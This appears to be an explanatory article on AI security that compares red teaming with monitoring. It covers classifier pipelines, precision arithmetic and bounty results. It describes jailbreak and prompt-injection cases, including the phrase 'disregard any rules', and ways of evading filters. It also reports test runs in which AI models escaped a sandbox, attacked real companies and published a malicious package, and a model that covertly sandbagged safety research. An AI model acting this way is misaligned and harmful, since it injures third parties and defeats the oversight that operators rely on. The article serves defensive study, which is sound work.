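# Active search for weaknesses and passive monitoring in the security of AI systems

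## What is the difference between searching for weaknesses and watching for attacks?

AI security concerns what an AI system does when somebody tries to misuse or mislead it. The systems covered here are language models (the programs behind chatbots) and agents (language models with access to tools such as a browser, an email account or a company's files). The organisation that runs a system, its operator, can learn that it is insecure in two ways. In active search, the operator attacks its own system to find weaknesses. In passive monitoring, it observes the inputs, outputs and actions from real use and flags those that look like an attack or a failure.

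Both practices came to AI from older fields. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces red teaming to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces represented the enemy. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency began using teams that played the attacker against classified computer systems. Red teaming now means an active search for weaknesses by people or programs that play the attacker under agreed rules. In automated red teaming, a program, usually another language model, writes the attacks, tries them and revises them.

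In computer security, the defenders are called the blue team. *Offensive Security for AI Systems* (Harguess and Ward, 2025) describes a red team and a blue team working on the same model, which outsiders can query over a network. The red team queries the model repeatedly to try to reconstruct its training data. The blue team limits the rate of queries, logs them and looks for patterns that suggest this kind of probing.

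### Weaknesses, jailbreaks and prompt injections

A weakness, or vulnerability, is a property of an AI system that lets some input or sequence of actions make the system do something its operator meant to prevent. A weakness need not involve an attacker. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) counts flaws that people trigger by accident as vulnerabilities, along with those that people exploit, and uses the word "attack" only for an adversary's intentional action.

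A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp, a customer of the delivery firm DPD, told its customer service chatbot to swear in its future answers and "disregard any rules". The chatbot swore and also wrote him a poem about how useless DPD was. *Delivery firm's AI chatbot swears at customer and criticises company* (Gregory, 2024) reported that DPD blamed an error after a system update and switched off the AI part of the chat. If the company was right about the update, the chatbot's safeguards may already have been weak before Beauchamp's request. A universal jailbreak is more serious because it works, with little change, on most of the requests that the safeguards should block.

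A prompt injection is an instruction placed in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, to divert the model from its user's task. A software developer who posts as tmuxvim, tired of automated messages from recruiters, added a few lines to a LinkedIn profile telling any AI that scanned it to write in the Old English of the year 900 and use the address "My Lord". Tom's Hardware's *LinkedIn user hides AI prompt injection in bio* reproduces one result, a job offer that opens with "My Lord Arthur" and describes the recruiter's client in something close to Old English. The model's user was the recruiter, and the developer changed its output without access to the recruiter's system.

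Usage varies, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang allow that a jailbreak can be one form or one goal of prompt injection. A practical way to tell them apart is by the attacker, who is typically the user in a jailbreak and a third party working against the user in an injection. Injection matters most for agents because a hijacked agent can act. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration against the company's own browser agent, in which an attacker planted an email with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and resigned on the user's behalf.

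### Why these weaknesses differ from software bugs

Prompt injection superficially resembles an older attack, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a field on a web page and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the data so that the database never treats user input as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why language models have no equivalent protection. He points out that a model only predicts the next token, a fragment of text, from all the text before it, and that it receives instructions and data in the same form. He concludes that developers may never fully mitigate prompt injection as they have SQL injection.

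Attackers can also reword a natural-language attack in endless ways. A filter that blocks "ignore previous instructions" does not stop the same instruction in different words. For the same reason, a replay test, which repeats a fixed set of known attacks, is a weaker check than an adaptive test, in which the attacker changes its attacks in response to the defence.

A language model's behaviour is also probabilistic. A conventional program normally does the same thing when given the same input in the same state, so testers can sort inputs into those that fail and those that do not. A language model samples its output, so it may refuse a request nine times and comply on the tenth. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a query produces a given behaviour the query's elicitation probability. They found many queries with a probability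 above zero but below 1%, including jailbreaks that the model refused on most tries.

Attackers who keep trying are therefore more likely to succeed. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* put the success rate of prompt injection at about 50% for attackers who get ten attempts. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would succeed about 6.7% of the time. Either number could be reported as an "attack success rate", the share of attempts or of attack scenarios that succeed, so readers need to know which one is meant.

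A repair seldom removes the whole class of attack. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) cites adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a classifier, as a problem on which researchers had made little progress in more than a decade. It advises security teams to record such a weakness as a class and each working attack as an instance of it, much as software security catalogues types of flaw separately from individual flaws. Reports from 2026 fit that advice. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four ways within ten days that July, all through the same flaw. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that training on more injection attacks had left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of attacks may be the same attack repeated many times.

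Ordinary computing also has weaknesses that cannot be fixed. Sinha and colleagues name Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, and the Border Gateway Protocol, which routes traffic across the internet and is too entrenched to replace. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) notes that researchers have not settled whether AI vulnerabilities are a separate category. Training against attacks can also help. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that success rates for prompt injection fell over the year as training methods improved. AI therefore differs from ordinary software in degree, but the difference is large enough to change the aim of security work. Because a single fix rarely removes a weakness in an AI system, operators use layered defence, placing several safeguards in series so that an attack must pass all of them.

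### Chosen inputs and received inputs

Software engineers worked out the theory of search and monitoring for conventional programs. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, distinguished "debug testing", in which the tester probes for failures, from "operational testing", in which the tester feeds the program the mix of inputs expected in real use and "waits for failures to surface spontaneously". They used the term "failure set" for the inputs on which a program fails.

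The idea also applies to language models, except that a language model may fail on a given input only some of the time. Here an input *x* is a whole conversation, including any documents the model reads during it, and *f(x)* is the probability that the system fails on *x*. For the programs that Frankl and colleagues modelled, *f(x)* is always 0 or 1, but for a language model it can also lie anywhere in between. The failure set is then every input for which *f(x)* is above zero, or above a level the operator will tolerate.

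Real use draws inputs from a distribution *P*, which engineers call the operational profile. It gives the frequency of each kind of request. A searcher draws from a different distribution, *Q*, of its own choosing. The failure rate per input is then

p = Σ P(x) f(x) in real use, and

q = Σ Q(x) f(x) in a search.

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) gives the first of these calculations for the simpler case of a deterministic program. If *n* inputs are independent, the chance that at least one causes a failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ in real use and 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ in a search.

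An operator who monitors cannot choose *P*, but *n* may be enormous. A searcher has far fewer tries and makes up for it by aiming at inputs that are likely to fail, which raises *q*. The searcher can also aim at the wrong inputs. Frankl and colleagues stress that how well debug testing finds faults depends on how well the tester's assumptions about faults match the real ones, and *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) cites research in which operational testing found bugs better than debug testing did.

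Either way, a person or program has to recognise the failure when it happens. A searcher can check for the failure it was trying to cause, but a monitor has to pick failures out of a large amount of harmless traffic. It usually does this with the help of a classifier, a model that scores whether traffic is harmful. If the monitor recognises a share *r* of failures, it flags *n × p × r* of them on average, along with some harmless conversations. The share of harmless traffic it flags is its false positive rate.

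### A failure in one conversation out of 10 million

Suppose a service handles 100 million ordinary conversations a day, and 1 in 10 million triggers a certain failure. The failure then occurs about 10 times a day on average, and only about one day in 22,000 would pass without it. If the operator takes 30 days to notice and repair the weakness, users encounter the failure about 300 times in those 30 days, which are part of the exposure window (the time from when a weakness appears to when it is repaired).

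Now suppose the operator had tested the system before release with 1 million prompts drawn from the same mix. The expected number of failures would be 0.1, and the chance of seeing at least one would be 1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^1,000,000, or about 9.5%. For a 95% chance, the operator would need about 30 million prompts. According to Jones and colleagues, evaluation sets usually contain only hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions a day. With 1,000 prompts, the chance of seeing this failure would be 1 in 10,000.

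A searcher with a good hunch does much better. If it suspects a certain kind of conversation, and 1 in 1,000 of the prompts it writes on that suspicion triggers the failure, about 3,000 prompts give it a 95% chance of finding the failure. If the hunch is wrong, *q* may be zero, and no number of prompts will help. The traffic still produces 10 failures a day for anyone able to recognise them.

Searching has the advantage when no user has yet tried an attack. The attack does not appear in the logs, however many conversations the operator stores and however good the classifier is, so only a search can find it before somebody uses it. OpenAI says that its automated attacker against the browser agent produced strategies that had not appeared in its human red teaming or in outside reports, though this is the company's account of its own product.

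The usual reasoning about rare faults also fails when there are attackers. Zhao recounts a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults were of a kind that each caused a failure about once every 5,000 years on average. In his illustration, removing 100 such faults cuts the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that appears every five years cuts it by 0.2. A developer who cares about reliability should therefore fix the 5,000-year faults last. But this assumes that users encounter faults at random. Someone who knows the triggering input can send it every day, and *P* changes as soon as the input becomes public. Zhao therefore distinguishes reliability from security, which involves adversaries.

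A tester can also use the two distributions together through importance sampling, which Zhao mentions. The tester deliberately oversamples risky inputs, then gives each failure a smaller weight, *P(x)/Q(x)*, to recover the rate in ordinary use. If the searcher above sends 10,000 prompts and sees 10 failures, and each failing input is 10,000 times as common in the test as in real traffic, the estimate comes back to 1 in 10 million. The tester needs a fair idea of *P*, which an operator gets largely from watching real use.

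### Release dates, blocking and detection

Active search and monitoring can both take place before or after a release, though people often assume that search comes before and monitoring after, and much practice follows that order. Majumdar and colleagues observe that no amount of testing before release can anticipate every problem, and that monitoring has to continue from there. But OpenAI also attacked its own browser agent while customers were using it, and shipped them a newly trained version because of what it found. Monitoring can start before general release in a beta test, where a limited group uses the product and the operator watches inputs that it did not choose.

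Whether a measure prevents attacks or only detects them is a separate distinction. A classifier that scores each message in real traffic as it arrives, and blocks those above some threshold, does both monitoring and prevention. If the same classifier runs overnight on stored conversations, it can only detect attacks, and this review after the fact is called offline monitoring. Active search doesn't stop attacks until the operator acts on a finding, for instance by training the model against it.

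Searching for weaknesses and watching for attacks differ more in the access they require than in their timing. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's parameters, so anyone can run a copy. The developer can still search for weaknesses by attacking its own copy, but it cannot monitor the traffic on other people's copies.

Deliberately searching stored logs for attacks shares features with both practices. For example, an analyst who suspects that someone is trying to make an agent leak files might search a month of records for signs of it. Like a red team's work, this search is active and starts from a guess about the attacker. But the inputs come from users, so the search is a form of monitoring by the definition above, and it can find only what someone has already tried.

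Monitoring includes looking for attempts that failed. David C notes that an attacker will probably have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls may reveal it early if the operator logs them. An analyst may then take a suspicious prompt from the log, reword it and send it to the system to see whether a variant gets through. At that point monitoring has become active search, because the analyst is choosing the inputs.

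## How does monitoring work, and what does it miss?

Operators of ordinary computer networks assume that some attacks will get through. Many run endpoint detection and response, in which software continuously monitors each machine and a team investigates anything suspicious. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* that applications built on language models need an equivalent. They start from the software engineering principle that no nontrivial system is free of defects, and add that attacks on language models often cause failures without the clear symptoms of a software crash. They conclude that operators should treat attacks as a normal operating condition. In their view, the lack of threat monitoring now holds back trustworthy deployment more than the models' limits do.

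Red teaming is a poor substitute for monitoring because an exercise normally ends on a set date, and the team looks for attacks that fit its threat model, a description of who might attack and what they want.

### From logs to banned accounts

Monitoring begins with logging. An agent's logs need to cover more than the conversation, because an attack may arrive through a document or a tool. Zhang and colleagues set out 14 categories of threat and match attack methods to the records that would reveal them. In one of their examples, an agent summarises a page of product reviews in which an attacker has hidden a claim that the user has authorised a tip to the page's creator, along with an instruction to call a payment tool. To trace this attack afterwards, the operator needs to know which document the agent retrieved, where it came from and when it last changed. The operator also needs a hash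 of the text, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the text.

The format of a tool's output is worth logging too, since a sentence of instructions in a field that should hold only "true" or "false" is a warning sign. Some signals take very little computation, such as the ratio of tokens to characters. Attackers sometimes put invisible characters between the letters of a forbidden word, which splits the word into many tokens and raises this ratio.

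Classifiers then score the traffic. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, does this. Several classifiers, themselves versions of Claude, run alongside a conversation, and each looks for one kind of harm. If a classifier detects a likely attempt to write malware, the system can add instructions to the model's prompt that steer its answer. In a narrow set of cases, the system stops the answer altogether.

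Some misuse is visible only across many conversations. For example, several thousand political posts from one account may be an influence operation, even though each post is unremarkable by itself. To review accounts offline, Anthropic uses hierarchical summarisation, in which a model summarises each interaction and then analyses the summaries together to find concerns about the account as a whole. Human investigators take the most serious cases. They compare an account's activity with typical use, check it against outside reports and follow the forums where attackers talk. They also try to link accounts that belong to the same organisation so the company can remove them together.

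Enforcement, the last step of the pipeline, ranges from a warning to a ban. Anthropic has analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It had found them through automated safeguards and human investigation, and it used the analysis to update its classifiers, which are the first step of the pipeline.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail the blocking stage of Anthropic's pipeline, which covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifiers are named after a "constitution" of written rules about what the model may and may not help with. Anthropic uses these rules to generate examples for training the classifiers.

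The previous version had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's response, and neither assessed the two together. Some attackers exploited this by scattering a harmful question across the functions of a computer program and telling the model to put the pieces together and answer. Others had the model disguise its answer, for instance by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that the response looked harmless without the prompt. Such disguises usually make the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% and 49% under two attacks of this type. The team saw the gap between the two attack scores as a worrying sign that attackers could find disguises that weaken the model less.

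The new design uses an exchange classifier, which scores the response in the context of the prompt. It checks the prompt first, then the response in batches of tokens while the model is still writing, so it can stop a response partway. Red teamers found serious weaknesses less than half as often as in the older system, but the classifier cost about 50% more to run.

To reduce the cost, the team added a smaller classifier that checked every exchange and passed about a tenth of them to the larger one. A first stage like this can produce many false positives without disrupting users, because a flag only sends the exchange for a second check. Together with more efficient models and software, the two-stage design cut the cost by a factor of 5.4.

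The team then replaced the first stage with a probe. While a language model generates text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which it normally discards. A linear probe turns them into a score at each token:

score = σ(w · h + c)

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights learned in training, *c* is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The model has already computed *h*, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

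Each example used to train the probe has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe must score every token. If two conversations open identically and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 throughout the shared opening, although nothing in it is harmful. The team instead gave most weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores, so the probe could score the opening as harmless without penalty. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token could not get a conversation flagged as harmful.

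In the finished system, the probe scores every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The final score gives the probe a weight of 55% and the classifier 45%. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic tested the system in a shadow deployment, which scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on it. Of every 100,000 queries, about 5,500 went to the classifier and about 50 received a final flag that would have led to a refusal. The system used about a fortieth of the computation that the single exchange classifier needed. Anthropic estimates that it would add roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

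Cunningham and colleagues define the resulting refusal rate of 0.05% as a share of all queries, while Anthropic's summary describes it as the rate on harmless queries. If attacks are rare, nearly all queries are harmless, so the false positive rate is at most about 0.05%. The size of the improvement depends on the baseline. The first published version of the classifiers refused 0.38% of production queries, but the older system in the team's own comparison refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate designs refused less than 0.04%. The final design needs less computation than those two and resists attacks better; red teamers found no universal jailbreak in about 1,700 hours. The refusal rate doesn't measure how many attacks the system missed in that month's traffic.

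### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations, of which 100 are malicious. A classifier that catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest will produce 95 true flags and about 50,000 false ones, so about one flag in 527 is correct.

The share of flags that are correct is called precision. If *b* is the share of conversations that are malicious (the base rate), *r* is the share of those that the classifier catches, and *a* is its false positive rate, then

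precision = br / (br + (1 − b)a).

With these numbers, *br* is 0.00000095 and (1 − *b*)*a* is about 0.0005, so precision is about 0.19%. Catching every attack would raise precision only to 0.20%, while halving the false positive rate would nearly double it.

A second stage helps much more. If it keeps 90% of the true flags and 0.1% of the false ones, about 86 true flags and 50 false ones remain, and precision rises to about 63%. At five minutes per flag, human reviewers would need about 11 hours to check them all, compared with about 4,200 hours for the first stage's flags. But the system now misses 14 or 15 of the 100 attacks instead of 5.

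This calculation assumes that the two stages make independent errors, but often they will not. If one classifier wrongly flags a toxicologist's question about nerve agents, another trained on the same examples may well do the same. If the second stage kept 10% of the false flags instead of 0.1%, about 5,000 would remain and precision would fall to 1.7%.

Cunningham and colleagues found that, on a collection of jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. This is some evidence for pairing a probe with a classifier that works from the text. But they measured the correlation on attacks, and the precision of the second stage depends on errors in harmless traffic. The probe also flagged more benign scientific requests than the external classifiers did.

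Linking conversations by account can also remove false alarms. Suppose the 100 million conversations come from 5 million accounts with 20 each, and five accounts hold all the malicious ones. If the operator investigated every account with at least one flag from the first classifier, it would investigate about 50,000 innocent users. Requiring three flags would reduce that number to fewer than one on average, and the operator would almost certainly still catch all five attackers. In practice, more innocent users would be investigated, because some people, such as the toxicologist, would be falsely flagged repeatedly.

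An attacker can defeat this kind of count by spreading the work across accounts. One person in Bangladesh ran an automated fake-news operation by rotating through 29 Claude accounts, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

### Findings from real traffic

Several cases in the report would have been hard to discover by testing the model. In one case, a China-based app studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play many of the people on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas talking with at least 25,000 people. The studio advertised the apps as fully human and also used paid workers, about one for every three personas, who could take video calls when a user became suspicious.

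The studio committed fraud through what it told its users and how it charged them. According to Anthropic, neither was visible in any exchange with Claude. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app. A red team could have tested whether Claude would play a romantic character, but legitimate apps also have romantic characters.

In another case, in May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, to spread more easily and evade the immune system. Because the application named a military research institute, Anthropic's investigators looked further. They found a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. Its developers had hidden where the traffic came from and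 had arranged to send another company's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

Monitoring can also catch an attacker's own active search. Some AI developers have tried to copy Claude's abilities by collecting the reasoning it produces before an answer and training their own models on it. One of them sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for getting Claude to reveal this reasoning. Most failed, but the developer used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. From the logs, Anthropic could see which of a real attacker's techniques worked and which failed, without having to run the experiment itself.

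These are Anthropic's accounts of its own work, and it chose the cases because they were notable or new. They show that monitoring finds some misuse, but not what share, because nobody knows how much went undetected. Anthropic also had outside help in some cases. It identified a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from a group that investigates the Wagner mercenary company. It found a Kenyan campaign of fake grassroots posts after OpenAI warned it about an actor who had returned to OpenAI's platform.

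### Harm that no single message reveals

Anthropic describes procurement as one of the hardest kinds of misuse to detect. A buyer in Russia used Claude to find intermediaries in China and Hong Kong for European goods with military uses, and to write emails that concealed who would receive the goods. The individual requests were for price quotations, tender documents and lists of suppliers, all routine office work.

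Biology presents a related problem, because the same experiment can serve medicine or a weapon. Anthropic describes two researchers in state-supported programmes who used Claude to study and redesign toxins, and its biological classifier did little to stop them. The company says this was by design, because the classifier is meant to stop novices from making known weapons capable of catastrophe, and these projects dealt with new compounds that might become painkillers. One of the researchers asked Claude to keep the descriptions of a toxin and a viral protein vague in progress reports, but Anthropic does not assert that the scientists in its biology cases intended harm. It concludes that a classifier cannot reliably determine a user's intent in such technical work, and that providers will need to verify who their users are.

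Account identity can also mislead monitors. A French-speaking activist who broke into the systems of European political organisations used only stolen access keys for a month. His tool rotated the keys to mix his requests with those of the legitimate owners. Counting flags by account would therefore have combined his record with a customer's.

### Traffic that nobody was watching

Even a good classifier can't detect misuse in traffic it never scores. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's blocking classifiers for biological and chemical weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted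 these people, but Anthropic said that many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less capable of the attackers it worries about.

The cause was a single setting, meant only for internal use, that switched off both the blocking and the recording of flags. Reviewers received no flags, which is also what they would have seen if there had been no attacks. The raw transcripts survived, so Anthropic could later run Claude Sonnet 5 over every message people sent in that period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

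That result is reassuring, though it depends on how well the scan worked. If the scan covered only the human side of each conversation, as The Next Web's description suggests, it could have missed requests whose meaning becomes clear only from the reply. Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the gap had raised the risk of real harm. It also said the discovery made it seem more likely that there were other, similar problems, and it raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low".

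A second failure concerned Anthropic's own tests. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched its records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, six ended in intrusions into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April.

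In each test, Claude's task was to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the tests had left the connection open. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and gained access to a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it before PyPI's security systems removed it about an hour later. In the last run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

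To measure what the models could do, Anthropic had run these tests without its usual classifiers and monitoring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company watched some high-risk tests in real time, but for most it ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A random 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 10% sample would have had about a 47% chance.

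Anthropic began searching all the runs for this particular failure on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The evidence had been in its records for up to three months. The two victim organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the incidents either. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that Anthropic had not fully answered whether these three incidents were the only ones. A search of transcripts cannot settle that question completely, since it finds only what the reviewers or their software recognise.

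Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked these attacks. Its tests now include a classifier that checks in real time for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, the system blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

Alerting a person does not guarantee the right response. Anthropic found that its monitors had correctly flagged flawed training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models learn, but human reviewers had sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives. Some of those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Low precision can add to this problem, because reviewers who have seen many false alarms may expect another.

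Monitors may also cover the right activity but fail to detect what is wrong with it. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its monitors had mostly missed it when a model covertly did poor work on safety research. The company measured the poor work by giving the model matched tasks.

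## How does active search work, by hand and by machine?

Active search starts with deciding what counts as a failure. For the classifiers that guard Claude against questions about weapons, a failure is a detailed, usable answer. For an agent that handles email, it might be a message sent on a stranger's instructions. People used to do most of the searching, but developers now automate a growing share of it.

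### Experts, bounties and contests

Expert red teams are most useful where only a specialist can tell whether an answer is dangerous. A paragraph about a pathogen, for example, may sound alarming but be useless to anyone who tried to follow it. Describing early work of this kind, Anthropic explains that causing harm often requires combining many accurate pieces of information. It estimates that specialists in the subject and in language models need to work together for at least 100 hours on one domain, and some of the subject specialists have to learn how to jailbreak a model first.

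Some of the knowledge is also secret. Staff of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the US nuclear stockpile, spent a year attacking Claude models in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a level of classification that allowed them to share it, and Anthropic used it to build a monitoring tool, a classifier that checks conversations in real time.

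Government teams from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute have attacked Anthropic's classifiers before and after release. They found that material could get past an early version if a note falsely claimed that a human had already reviewed it. Anthropic has since fixed that weakness.

A bug bounty pays outsiders for weaknesses they report. It brings in people with varied habits and backgrounds, and the operator pays only for results. The rules influence what those people look for. In the bounties behind *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the top prize ranged from $25,000 to $35,000, and the payment rose with the number of test questions a jailbreak could get the model to answer. Cunningham and colleagues cared most about universal jailbreaks, so they later raised the rewards for those and cut them for narrow ones. They also added 5% for each especially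 detailed answer. Giving participants sample questions with marking schemes improved the submissions.

Some participants may have joined for free access to a model rather than to attack it, so the team counted queries only from users whose messages the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time.

Prizes also depend on some measure of severity, since a jailbreak may produce anything from a mildly rude answer to a working cyberattack. Anthropic says developers and governments have no agreed scale for severity. It published a draft scale together with a bounty programme for cyber jailbreaks in its model Fable 5.

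### The record of Anthropic's classifiers

The longest public record of people searching for weaknesses in one kind of safeguard is for Anthropic's classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first large trial. Anthropic gave invited jailbreakers ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer all ten in detail. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, by Anthropic's estimate, and none succeeded.

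That prototype refused too many harmless questions and cost too much to run. Anthropic built a more practical version and, from 3 to 10 February 2025, invited the public to try to make a guarded model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks universal and another borderline, because its finder had to feed the model parts of the answer to the last question. The company had promised $10,000 to the first entrant to pass all eight questions and $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak. It added prizes for the other two entrants and paid $55,000 in total.

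The contest drew 339 people, who spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats. Their success could mean that the public version was weaker than the prototype, but there is too little data to tell. If universal jailbreaks turned up at a steady rate of one per 3,700 hours, a trial of 3,000 hours would still have a 44% chance of finding none. At the usual 95% confidence, finding none in 3,000 hours rules out only rates above about one per 1,000 hours. In real searches the rate varies, because skilled jailbreakers find more per hour than beginners and everyone improves with practice.

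Anthropic points out that the contest was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them and fixed the weakness.

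Cunningham and colleagues then ran bounties against four successive designs. They counted a jailbreak as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of eight questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. A universal jailbreak had to get such answers to all eight.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
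| Separate classifiers for prompt and response | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Single exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty |
| Final version with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | None |

The people who found the four universal jailbreaks against the oldest design reported spending 27 hours on average. The one against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. The final version withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts.

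The trend is encouraging, but the last row is based on a single discovery. If the final version had been as easy to break as the oldest, red teamers would have found about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. If it had been as easy to break as the two-stage version, that chance would have been 48%. The bounties therefore give fair evidence of an improvement over the oldest design, but very little evidence of an improvement over the two-stage version. Rule changes complicate the comparison with the oldest design, because participants in the later bounties had larger prizes and more guidance, which should have made weaknesses easier to find.

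A footnote in the same paper qualifies the third row. Expert red teamers working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and substantial effort, although several hundred thousand attempts by bounty participants had found none. The team also learned that a bug in the surrounding software can act as a jailbreak by letting text past a classifier that would have caught it.

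During 2026, human testers found fewer and fewer weaknesses. SC Media reported in June that more than 1,000 hours of red teaming on Fable 5 had produced a handful of successful jailbreaks. The Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi (智东西) reported two more results in *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), an article about Anthropic's automated red teaming system, Anvil. In one bounty on Anthropic's biological classifiers, testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three others. Two outside expert teams spent over 225 hours and 42,000 requests testing the cyber safeguards of Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 without finding a universal jailbreak.

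Anthropic suspected that such results meant people had become too slow to find severe jailbreaks, though the results could also mean that few remained. An attacker can spend months on a released model, while its developer may have only hours or days to test it before release.

### The automated loop

Most automated red teaming follows the same loop. One model plays the attacker, the system under test is the target, and a judge decides whether the attack worked:

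```
for each goal:
    history = empty
    repeat until the budget runs out:
        attack = attacker(goal, history)
        answer = target(attack)
        score  = judge(goal, answer)
        add attack, answer and score to history
        if score >= threshold:
            save the attack for review
            stop
```

The goal might be to make an agent send a private file to an outside address. The target should be the whole system, including its classifiers and tools, because an attack that works on the bare model may fail against the product. The test is adaptive because the attacker has a history of its earlier attempts. It can change its approach if the target refused the last attempt outright or complied with the first half of the request. The same program would run a replay test if it had no history and used a stored list of attacks instead of the attacker.

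A system that blocks most prompts in a fixed test can still fail against people who adapt their attacks. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%, but participants in a public challenge found a universal jailbreak within a week.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), an outside study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, found a similar pattern among automated attacks. It tested four families of attack on Anthropic's models, using 7,826 harmful goals. Attacks that only disguised a request in a fixed way almost never worked. The most successful method searched a tree of attacks, in which the program pursues several lines of attack at once, extends the promising ones and drops the rest. The study's first version reports that this method broke Opus 4.8 on 11.5% of the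 goals, while no method broke Fable 5 on more than 6.1%. The program could attempt each goal many times.

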